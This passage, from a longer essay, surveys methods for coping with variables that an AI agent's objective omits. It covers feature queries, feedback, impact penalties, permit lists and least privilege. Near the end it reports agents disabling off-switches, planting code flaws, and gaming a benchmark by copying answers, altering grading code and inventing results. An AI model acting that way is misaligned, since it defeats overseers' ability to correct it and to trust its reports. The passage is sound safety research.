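P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)).

If β_i is 0, the weight θ_i drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations contain no information about it. The algorithm looks for such features and then asks about them:

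1. It computes how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursued the feature and some of whom ignored it.
3. It calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.
4. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.
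5. It learns the weights again, relying on the new demonstrations for the features it asked about and on the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, a demonstrator whose reward depended on four features gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of them, then up to five more on request. Asking about the features the algorithm had flagged generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones. The benefit was small when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

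Merker and colleagues also had 12 people move a real robot arm by hand. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task badly, and after the robot had told them which feature it was unsure about. Rewards were scaled so that their range across the test paths was 1. Demonstrations after an explanation improved the robot's reward by 0.021 on average. Unguided demonstrations lowered it by 0.018, and demonstrations after watching the robot lowered it by 0.016.

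Much of this advantage came from the last step of the algorithm. Once the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the explanations did change what people attended to. Participants who had heard one mostly reported emphasizing the right feature, while those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem, even though they had just heard a list of all four objectives. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to spot an omission by watching an agent.

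The study did not test whether anyone can discover a variable that is missing from the list of candidate features. Participants knew all four objectives in advance, and the robot always named the right feature. The algorithm also takes the list as given, so it can find a variable that the teacher neglected only if whoever compiled the list included it.

Each feature added to the list doubles the number of possible sets of neglected features, so longer lists take much more computation. Four features give 16 sets, eight give 256, and 30 give more than a billion. The algorithm therefore works best with a short list, but short lists are the most likely to be missing a feature.

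A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot shows the person two paths and she picks the one she prefers. The robot starts with fairly firm beliefs about the features she demonstrated well, no beliefs about the ones she neglected, and a weight close to zero for any feature it has classed as irrelevant. Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, this gave 13.0 per cent more reward after five questions than a standard method, and 30.8 per cent more in the best case. In a second study with 12 participants, both the better starting beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the result.

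This study also gave the robot the correct classification of every feature. In real use, mistakes in the classification would carry over into the robot's starting assumptions. The worst mistake for this purpose would be to class something important as irrelevant, because the robot would then treat it as probably unimportant and ask about other things. The explanations also have a drawback, because a person who concentrates on the laptop at the robot's request is less likely to mention something that nobody has listed.

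### Corrections that nothing on the list explains

A person's correction can reveal that a robot's list of features is incomplete. Merker and colleagues cite work by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018 and 2020) in which a robot checks how well its known features explain what a person does. If the person pushes the robot's arm aside and no combination of those features explains the push, the robot learns little from it, to avoid adjusting the wrong weights.

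Suppose the caretaker of the office building keeps turning the basement fans back on. Neither the energy bill nor the office temperature explains this, so the agent has evidence that its objective omits something. It can't tell what, but it can alert the owners, who can ask the caretaker.

The signal is ambiguous, however. Clumsy or mistaken corrections are also hard to explain, so the agent may dismiss a real omission as noise. It may also wrongly attribute the correction to a variable it already knows. If the fans also cool the ground floor slightly, for example, the agent may conclude that the caretaker wants cooler offices and lower the thermostat. The method also works only if the caretaker knows about the archive and can intervene.

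### Feedback after deployment

Saisubramanian and colleagues have an agent learn about side effects while it is in use. In their main example, a robot has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Its designers overlooked a rug, which gets dirty when the robot pushes the box across it. The robot learns a penalty for the damage from people's reactions to what it does.

The robot treats this penalty as a second objective, ranked below its task. The designers set a slack, the amount of task performance the robot may give up to avoid damage. If the fastest route takes 20 seconds and the slack is 3, the robot can take any route of up to 23 seconds to get around the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid the damage entirely, if some route does.

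Experiments on simulated 15-by-15 grids compared several kinds of feedback. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and gives it a better action, required few samples but constant supervision. When people approved or rejected randomly chosen actions, 500 samples were enough to cut the damage considerably. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained no information about places the demonstrator hadn't visited. When people objected only to severe damage, the robot did not learn about mild damage.

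The researchers then removed the type of floor surface from the robot's representation of the world, because designers might leave it out as irrelevant to moving boxes. The robot learned less well because the feedback now seemed inconsistent. Pushing the box was sometimes fine and sometimes bad, and the robot could not perceive the difference. If a quarter of its pushes cross the rug and each of these incurs a penalty of 10, the robot will learn an average penalty of 2.5 for pushing the box anywhere, which gives it no reason to avoid the rug in particular.

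A person can sometimes fix the problem without teaching the robot anything, for example by moving the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping and give an algorithm that chooses among possible changes. The robot no longer has to perceive the rug, but somebody still has to notice the dirt, and people have to list the possible changes beforehand.

The learning method works only when damage is tolerable, always follows from the same action in the same state, and is apparent immediately. The archive fits these conditions poorly because mould takes time to grow after the fans stop, and it may be years before anyone opens the boxes. By then the agent will have taken thousands of other actions, and the records cannot be saved.

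### Revising the proxy repeatedly

Designers can also plan from the start to revise the objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, the human looks at the state of the world at fixed intervals and then keeps the current proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Without further assumptions, this guarantees her no gain. Her best worst-case strategy is to switch the agent off at once, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3), because an agent could raise revenue by a tiny amount ε while lowering content diversity by 1/ε. The proxy would still go up, but for a small enough ε the human would lose heavily before her first check.

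Theorem 3 rules this out by assuming an efficient agent, but its guarantee for a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes holds only near the current state. Proposition 4 turns this into a continuing process by limiting the agent's speed. If the guarantee holds within a distance of 0.5 from the current state, and the agent moves at most 0.1 a day, a check every five days is enough. If the proxy has room for J attributes, the designer can keep improving matters this way until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. She must also be sure the agent won't interfere with her revisions.

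A designer has to rank all L attributes to choose the J most sensitive ones. Suppose the designers of the recommendation system try to follow this rule with room for two attributes. They know about A, B and C but not about community well-being, D, which again has a weight of 3. The system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), and the proxy is A + B.

The starting state uses only 80 of the budget of 100, so an efficient agent begins by spending the other 20. This moves the state to (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) and raises true utility from 28 to 31.5. At that point A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.13, C has 0.08 and D has 0.25. Designers who knew about D would now add it to the proxy, but these designers rank only the attributes they know about, so they keep A + B.

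From here the agent can keep raising A and B by draining D alone, until it reaches (5.66, 5.66, 6, 0). Even there, A and B are slightly more sensitive than C (0.088 versus 0.083), so the designers never have a reason under the rule to change the proxy. At every check they see A + B + C rising, from 10 at the start to 17.3 at the end. Meanwhile, true utility falls from its peak of 31.5 to 17.3.

Checking more often wouldn't have helped the designers, because they would have made the same comparison each time. Revision can uncover D only if its decline affects something the designers look at, such as whether users complain or leave. Revision then works much like feedback after deployment, and also depends on the designers seeing the harm while they can still reverse it.

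### Asking people what they want

Designers could avoid some of this damage by interviewing people before they build anything. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure in which people who are not experts in machine learning list every objective they can think of, then ask why each one matters. Someone planning a self-driving car might write "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", and find that both serve the more basic objective of saving time. Asking why "drive smoothly" matters might lead to passengers' comfort. The answers can suggest further objectives, and people then ask the same question about those.

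This is a good way to find the ends behind a list of means. If the owners of the office building ask why the offices should be at 20 degrees, they may arrive at the health of their staff, and from there at the quality of the air. Asking why won't lead them to the archive, because it has nothing to do with why they want warm offices. Shi and Knox have people continue until the basic objectives satisfactorily cover the ones they started with. This tests the result against the original list, so it can't detect that the list was too short.

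The next step of the procedure can even create an omission. People translate each objective into measurable variables and draw a diagram of which variables cause which. To reduce the number of measurements, they may drop a variable if the objective includes all of its causes. For example, the owners might list the condition of the records but decide to measure only humidity and temperature in the basement. If they haven't thought of a leaking pipe as a third cause, they have removed a variable they knew about and left nothing in the objective that would register the leak.

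In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) replace the people with language models. One model plays a stakeholder, or a group of them, and another plays a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and of what the agent can observe. Their conversation is meant to bring out the different objectives people might have, settle which ones the agent could measure, and turn those into code. The system then generates pairs of possible outcomes, and a person or a model chooses between them to determine the weight of each objective.

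The experiments involved no human stakeholders, so they don't show whether real ones would raise other objectives or could judge between imaginary outcomes that may be physically impossible. The measurability filter would also exclude the archive if the basement had no sensor. But the owners could read the transcript. If a simulated stakeholder had mentioned stored documents before the facilitator ruled them out, that remark might be more useful to the owners than the finished reward function, because they could then install a sensor.

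### Language models as a source of forgotten considerations

In the same paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how well language models construct objectives. They took tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the model, and measured how closely the model's version agreed with the original in ranking 500 outcomes. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. All the experiments used the model Gemini 3.

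One task was to administer insulin to a patient with diabetes, with a hidden reward function that put health risks first. The table shows the average agreement over three runs:

| What the model received | Direct request for a reward function | Conversation and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 0.16 | not in this comparison |
| Realistic description of the goals | 0.27 | 0.85 |
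| Very detailed description of the goals | 0.21 | 0.84 |

If no outcomes tie, a score of 0.21 means that the two rankings agree on about 60 per cent of pairs, and 0.84 means about 92 per cent. But the conversation did worse than a direct request on one traffic-control objective, and on another it scored 0.97 while the direct request with the detailed description scored 1.00.

Another model had written the very detailed description after reading the code of the hidden reward function, so a score of 0.21 suggests that Gemini 3 was given the relevant considerations but combined them badly. The low scores are therefore not really evidence that the model omitted things. The high scores are more encouraging, because they suggest that the two models derived a usable set of features without a ready-made list. But the experiment could only detect omissions relative to reward functions that other researchers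 had written. If those researchers forgot something, a model that also omitted it would lose no points. Bond and colleagues had the same problem with their master list of students' objectives.

A language model can also remove considerations. In the coffee-cup simulations, Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to shorten the list of candidate features before the analysis began. This let the robot concentrate on four relevant features when the list also contained an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. But the researchers instructed the model to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it in unclear cases. The humidity of a basement could easily fail that test for an agent that heats offices, and the filter would then omit a variable that somebody had remembered to list.

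Some developers use language models to add to an objective during training. They grade answers to open-ended questions against a rubric, a list of criteria, and a model reads the latest answers and proposes criteria that the rubric lacks. This suits faults that optimization pressure itself produces. If the trained model starts padding its answers or flattering its readers, the fault appears in the text, and a new criterion can penalize it from then on. A grader that sees only the text cannot observe harm that happens elsewhere, such as a reader acting on bad advice.

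Language models are trained on far more text than any design team has read, so a model might well suggest that damp damages paper. But its training gives it no information about whether this building has an archive. It would probably help the owners most by asking a question they can easily check, such as whether anything in the basement is sensitive to humidity. Its suggestions are likely to be weakest on matters that people seldom write about, which the designers may overlook too.

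### Estimating how many omissions remain

After a search, designers can apply the capture–recapture method to their lists of omissions to estimate how many they are still missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two teams separately look for variables that an objective leaves out. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 per cent. If it has also found 30 per cent of all the omissions there are, its 15 imply a total of 50. In general, the estimate is

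N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number that both found. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different omissions, so about 21 remain.

The estimate is rough because the teams have so few entries in common. One fewer match would raise the estimated number remaining to 30, and one more would lower it to about 15. The teams also have to decide whether entries such as "damp in the basement" and "condition of the records" count as the same omission.

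A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes the teams search independently and that every omission is equally easy to find. In practice, some omissions are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone. Suppose there are really 100, of which 20 are obvious and 80 obscure, and each team finds 70 per cent of the obvious ones and 5 per cent of the obscure ones. On average, they would get these results:

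| Omissions | Total | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Obscure | 80 | 4 | 0.2 |
| All | 100 | 18 | 10 |

The formula gives 18 × 18 / 10, or about 32. The teams have found 26 items between them, so they would conclude that about 6 remain, when 74 actually do. Both teams found the easy items, so their lists overlap heavily, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of the total.

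Omissions that neither team is able to find don't affect any of these numbers, so the first pair of teams would get an estimate of 50 whether there were none of these or a thousand. Two teams that brainstorm with the same language model will tend to produce more matches, which lowers the estimate even though they haven't found more omissions. It is better to choose people who know different things, such as an engineer and an archivist. But if they divide the work, so that one inspects the machinery and the other the contents of the rooms, they will have few matches and the estimate will be too high.

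When teams have searched the same areas, a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking or to delay deployment, but a low one may only mean that the teams think alike.

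## Limiting how much an agent changes

An agent does not harm a variable that it leaves unchanged, even if its designers never thought of that variable. Designers who require an agent to leave variables unchanged might not need to search for the ones they left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in the same model. The agent must keep every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value, and the proxy is the human's utility function with those starting values filled in. By Proposition 2, the proxy score then equals true utility in every state the agent may enter, so raising the proxy score raises true utility by the same amount.

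In the running example, an agent that holds C and D at 6 can use only the 20 units of budget left over in the starting state. Using them raises A and B to 3.74 each and utility from 16 to 19.48, close to the maximum of 20. The gain is 3.48 whatever D is worth, because D does not change.

The gain depends entirely on that slack. If D had started at 7.48 instead of 6, there would have been no slack, so A and B could not have risen together without C or D falling, and the agent would have achieved nothing.

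But the designers don't know about D, so they can only tell the agent to hold C fixed. The agent then drains D to 0, and utility ends at 17.31, almost the same as when the designers added C to the proxy. Either result is a serious loss if D has a weight of 3. Designers who restrict an agent variable by variable can leave one out, just as they can when they write an objective that way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to protect "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

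### Measuring change without naming variables

To avoid listing variables, researchers have tried to penalize change in general. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world, and designers can subtract that score from the agent's reward. According to *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), an impact measure needs a default world to compare with, a way to measure the difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do.

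Counting every change an agent makes doesn't work well, because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. Counting only displaced objects doesn't distinguish a robot that moves a crate across the floor from one that wedges it permanently in a corner.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They called the method attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that it never has to carry out. For each action, the agent works out how well it could still do on each of these goals, and compares that with how well it could do if it did nothing for one step:

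Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Its reward for the action is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R(s, a) is the reward that the proxy objective gives for action a in state s.
- Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best on that goal. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step.
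- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- Scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). Dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, and could score 10, 8 and 6 on them if it did nothing. If it wedges the crate in the corner, it could score 10, 5 and 7. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, and the scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. With λ at 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 4/24, or about 0.11, so wedging the crate is worthwhile only if the robot gains more than that on its task.

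The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that avoids being shut down can do better on almost every goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would leave it free to disable its off-switch.

### Why arbitrary goals might protect an unknown one

Turner and colleagues argue that very different goals depend on the same things. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor or breaking equipment hinders every goal that requires a clean floor or working equipment. If the designers' real wishes also depend on the floor or the equipment, an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will tend to protect what those wishes require.

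As a simplified example, suppose a robot can reach nine states, and each auxiliary goal assigns every state a random value between 0 and 1. The robot does best on a goal by settling in the state with the highest value, which averages 0.9. If wedging the crate puts five of the nine states out of reach, that average falls to 0.8. For any one goal, there is a five-in-nine chance that the best state was among those lost. With five random goals, the chance that at least one loses its best state is 1 − (4/9)⁵, or about 98 per cent, even if none of the goals mentions crates.

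The same calculation is less encouraging for a large world. If the robot can reach 1,000 states and loses 500 of them, the best state for about half of all random goals is among those lost. But the average value of the best reachable state falls only from 0.999 to 0.998, because another state is nearly always almost as good. Real agents also care how long a state takes to reach, which reduces the number of states that matter, but purely random goals could give a very weak signal in a complicated environment.

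Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a more formal justification. In their model, an agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, and a human later reveals the true one. They prove that the best policy until then balances the average reward across the possibilities against the agent's ability to pursue whichever one turns out to be true.

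The result makes two assumptions that matter for unknown omissions. First, the agent observes the complete state of the world, so the state must already include the variable nobody thought of. Second, the correction eventually comes. The owners of the office building may never learn that they should have told the agent about the archive, and as the expected wait for a correction grows without limit, the best policy is to maximize the average reward.

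### Tests in simulated worlds

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters secretly subtracted 2 from its score if it caused a particular side effect. It had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning random values to the states. The full version of the method had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead.

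| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Attainable utility preservation | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | failed | passed | passed |
| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed |
| Disabling its own off-switch | failed | passed | failed |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | passed | passed | failed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

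Relative reachability is an alternative measure that penalizes an agent for making states unreachable. In the crate test, attainable utility preservation succeeded with just five random auxiliary goals. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agents never reached the goal.

The results depended heavily on the choice of default world. An agent that compared its situation with the starting state blocked the pallet, because the pallet's movement counted as a change. An agent that compared its situation with a world in which it had never acted rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. An agent that compared its situation with what would happen if it did nothing from the present moment on avoided both problems.

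These worlds had only dozens of states, and the agent could observe everything in them. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The paper that introduced the game, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), had concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments like the game's.

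The agent's task was to build certain patterns or remove certain cells. Its reward ignored the green cells, which were fragile, so they played the part of an omitted variable. Random goals over so many states would have taken far too long to learn. Instead, the researchers trained a neural network to compress what was on the screen into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They compared the result with an agent that had no penalty:

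| Task | Damage to green cells, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, with few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

This is evidence that a penalty can protect something specified in neither the task nor the auxiliary goal. But the protection was partial and varied. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the agent did just over half the usual damage, rather than 28 per cent. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the grid worlds, but using four or eight gave poor results here, which surprised the researchers. They also tested the agents in the same environments used for training.

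A much cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its initial state, protected green cells better in the second and third tasks, though the agent earned less reward. Little else moved in those tasks, so the agent caused almost every change. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

### Reachable states and permitted changes

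Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability and then refined it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). If the agent needs N steps to get from state s to state x, the reachability of x from s is γ to the power N, or 0 if it can never get there. The measure compares the present state s with a default state b:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

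where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. This is close to attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary goal per state, counting only decreases. In the calculation above, losing five of nine easily reachable states scores about 0.56, and losing 500 of 1,000 scores about 0.5, so the penalty doesn't fade as the world grows.

The measure takes a lot of computation because it needs the reachability between every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs. It also penalizes the loss of a state that nobody wants as much as the loss of one that people care about deeply. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, but then the designer has to know which states matter, and the measure was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

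A permit list forbids everything except what is on it. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 forum post by TurnTrout, applies this to changes in objects. The agent keeps a probability for what each object is, such as 95 per cent for "vase". It learns permitted changes from examples and is penalised whenever its actions shift those probabilities in any other way. In 100 random grid worlds, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases, while an agent with a permit list broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise.

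Suppose the list for the heating agent allows an office to go from cool to warm and a fan to go from on to off. The agent avoids any change that isn't on the list, so its designers don't have to think of "dry paper to mouldy paper" to prevent it. TurnTrout argues that gaps in the list therefore lead to missed opportunities, whereas gaps in an objective can ruin the archive.

This only works if the agent has separate categories for dry and mouldy paper. If it recognizes only boxes, it won't detect that the records inside have gone mouldy. TurnTrout says the method assumes that the agent's categories describe the vast majority of bad side effects, at least indirectly. An agent with a permit list may also stop people from making changes that aren't on the list, such as clearing out the basement when the caretaker wants to.

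### How an unknown omission gets past an impact measure

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) relates the open problems of impact measures to basic design decisions, several of which can leave the archive unprotected.

Suppose the heating agent uses attainable utility preservation, but the basement has no sensors. The agent's description of the world contains office temperatures, energy use and fan settings. That description is the same whether the records are dry or mouldy, and so is the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so the penalty for mould is zero however large λ is. TurnTrout gives a similar example for permit lists, in which passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive destroys its contents but leaves an object that still looks like a hard drive. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues note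 that nobody had yet evaluated their method in worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

The owners could install a humidity sensor, but the auxiliary goals might not depend on its readings. If those goals reward only office temperatures, a damp basement affects none of them. A compressed summary like SafeLife's might also leave out humidity, especially if it barely changed during training because the fans were always on. Turner and colleagues suggest taking auxiliary goals from tasks the agent has already learned, such as handling vases or cleaning. The agent would then be careful with anything that affects those tasks. But the person choosing the tasks would still be deciding what to protect, and would probably overlook the archive again.

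Even a goal that rewards dry air would do little to protect the records. The agent can dry the basement at any time by turning the fans back on, so it never loses the ability to achieve that goal. The penalty would reflect the mould only if a goal depended on the condition of the records. And since the penalty concerns the agent's own abilities, an agent that had scanned every page and could print new copies might receive almost no penalty for letting the originals rot.

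Harm can also build up in steps too small to attract much of a penalty. Suppose that each step lasts an hour, that doing nothing means leaving all settings as they are, and that one auxiliary goal does depend on the records. When the agent switches off the fans, it compares this with leaving them on. In both cases, it assumes that an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would do its best from the next hour onwards, and so would have the fans running. The penalty therefore reflects only one hour of damp. After that, doing nothing means leaving the fans off, so the penalty is zero for the rest of the four months (about 2,900 hours) while the mould spreads.

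The basic version of the method failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test because of the same weakness. To fix this, they had the agent predict what would happen if it did nothing for several steps after each option, and compare the results. This worked with nine steps in a grid world. Mould takes longer than nine hours to grow, and looking further ahead helps only if the agent's model predicts that damp paper will rot.

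Reversible harm is a particular problem in the running example because the recommendation system can move a little of D into A and then move it back. Turner and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that if an agent can get from one state to another in one step and return in one step, the attainable value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs by at most 1 between the two states. With γ at 0.996, the largest possible difference is 250. Unless λ is high enough to block small changes of every kind, the system could drain community well-being to zero and still be able to restore it, but the designers would never ask it to restore D because they don't know that D exists.

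Finally, the default world, which an impact measure uses for comparison, may contain the same harm. If a self-driving car does nothing on a bend, it leaves the road, so a measure that compares its actions with doing nothing does not penalize a crash. The heating agent would present the same problem if the fans stopped unless it renewed a command every hour. Doing nothing would then ruin the records too, so the measure would not penalize the agent for letting the fans stop, even though the caretaker kept them running before it arrived. Krakovna and colleagues propose better defaults, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. A designer would have to know that the fans matter to choose a default that keeps them on.

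### What the agent has to represent

With a general impact measure, designers no longer need to know which variables matter, but the agent's representation of the world must include those variables, and the measure must respond when they change. This can be much easier to arrange. For example, a building might have humidity sensors on every floor because they came with the ventilation system, and a camera in the basement to deter burglars, even if nobody considered how either relates to paper.

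Naiff and Goel give further reasons why impact may be easier to specify than value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change. If designers overestimate the impact of something, the agent may perform somewhat worse but will not be less safe. Designers can also measure impact by tracking things that nobody values for their own sake, as long as those things change whenever something valuable does.

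Armstrong and Levinstein took this last idea to an extreme, as Naiff and Goel describe. Their agent would predict billions of assorted facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and avoid actions that changed them. This might prevent the agent from causing a global catastrophe that nobody had foreseen, because a catastrophe would change many of the facts at once. It is unlikely to protect the archive, because mould in one basement has no predictable effect on such facts.

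Adding more variables creates another problem, because the measure must weigh them against each other. Naiff and Goel discuss an agent that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If the measure is the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that a useful measure has to reflect what people care about. If so, designers still need to know something about what people value, though perhaps only enough to recognize which kinds of change are large.

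The representation also has to remain suitable as the agent learns. TurnTrout describes an agent that must not break up a tiled floor. If it starts to see the floor as a collection of separate tiles, it may no longer count removing them as breaking anything. Naiff and Goel add that an agent has an incentive to alter its own model so that its actions appear to have little impact, and say that researchers have barely studied either problem.

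### Language-model agents

Side effects are common among language-model agents that act by calling software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorized side effect, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks. The benchmark would miss harm that its creators hadn't anticipated, because it checks each run against fixed rules about what the user authorized.

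As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of attainable utility preservation with arbitrary auxiliary goals on a language-model agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures an agent's capabilities without reference to a particular goal, but uses the result to evaluate agents, not to limit them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. POLAR has a similar aim to relative reachability but works by controlling access to tools.

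The closest test is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. Each model rates a proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between the two ratings. In one experiment, an agent repaired 300 software faults, sometimes with instructions to add a security flaw. A weaker model reviewed each repair ten times, and those reviews determined the penalty.

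Without a penalty, the agent's chosen repairs contained a planted flaw in 55.0 per cent of cases and solved the original problem in 29.0 per cent. With a target of 5 per cent for flaws, 5.0 per cent contained a flaw and 14.3 per cent solved the problem. Always choosing the cautious default would have solved 12.0 per cent. The reviewers saw only the proposed code and a few random files from the same project, with no list of flaws to look for. So this is some evidence that a general penalty can work on a language-model agent even if nobody names the harm in advance.

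Adjusting λ is less suited to unknown omissions. After every action, the method changes λ by η × (loss − target), where η is a step size, so the penalty becomes stricter after harm and looser after a safe result. The experimenters knew which repairs contained planted flaws and could record a loss each time. If nobody recognizes a harm, the recorded loss is zero, and the method treats the action as safe. With the experiment's step size of 0.3 and target of 0.05, λ would fall by 0.015 after each such action until it reached zero.

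## Limiting what an agent has access to

The owners of the office building could protect their archive without an impact measure by never connecting the agent to the basement fans. The agent would then need no humidity sensor and no model of how paper rots, because it could not switch the fans off. Designers can limit an agent's means without a formula for what is valuable by choosing which tools and files it may use, disconnecting it from networks, stopping it after a set time, or training it in a way that discourages long plans.

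A time limit can stop slow damage from building up. Suppose the agent controls the fans, but its settings lapse every evening and the building returns to the ones it used before the agent arrived. The basement is then damp for ten hours at a time instead of four months, and mould may never take hold. The owners only need to know that the building ran on the old settings for years, even if they don't know why those settings were good for it.

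### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among eight design principles for shared computers. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the access the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, in an airline's booking system, a reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings, while a gate clerk can also print the full passenger list.

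Designers can apply this principle without predicting what might go wrong, because they only need to know what the job requires, and they usually do. The owners know that keeping offices at 20 degrees requires the radiators and thermostats on the office floors. They would not give the agent access to the basement fans, which the job doesn't require, even if nobody remembered the archive.

Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to enter from the street. The rule amounts to a permit list for tools and files. Such a list works even if the agent can't recognize objects, whereas TurnTrout's permit list covered changes to objects and so worked only if the agent could tell dry paper from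 mouldy paper.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that designers of any large system will not think carefully enough about some of its contents, so it is safer to refuse access by default. They also pointed out that if a permit list omits something the program needs, the program stops working and somebody soon notices, whereas if a list of prohibitions omits something dangerous, everything appears to work. Owners who forget to permit a radiator on the third floor will hear about a cold office the same morning, but owners who forget to forbid the fans will not find out until somebody opens a box of records.

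Suppose the building has 40 devices that software can control. Five of them could cause serious damage, and the owners have recognized three of the five. A list of prohibitions covers those three and leaves the agent with 37 devices, including both of the dangerous ones that nobody recognized. A permit list contains only the six devices that the job needs, none of which the owners believe to be dangerous. If the two unrecognized dangers are equally likely to be any of the 37, the chance that at least one is on the permit list is

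1 − (31/37 × 30/36) = 0.30.

The permit list therefore reduces the chance that the agent controls a dangerous device from 100 per cent to 30 per cent, even if no one has identified the danger. The real chance may be higher than 30 per cent, because the devices a job requires are often the powerful ones.

### What happened when a benchmark removed unnecessary access

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested limits of this kind on language-model agents. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did data-processing and programming tasks using a command line, Python and a set of files. In the basic environment, some of those files were unrelated to the instructions, including one that contained answers the agent was supposed to work out for itself. Thaman modelled this on public benchmarks, which often leave their test files where an agent can read them.

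A run counted as an exploit if, for example, the agent copied those answers, altered the code that measured its performance, or invented results for a step it had skipped. Thaman then tightened the environment with four measures, separately and together:

| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Basic | 6.5% |
| Access only to files the task requires | 4.1% |
| Unpredictable file names or markers | 5.2% |
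| Grading that the agent cannot alter | 3.8% |
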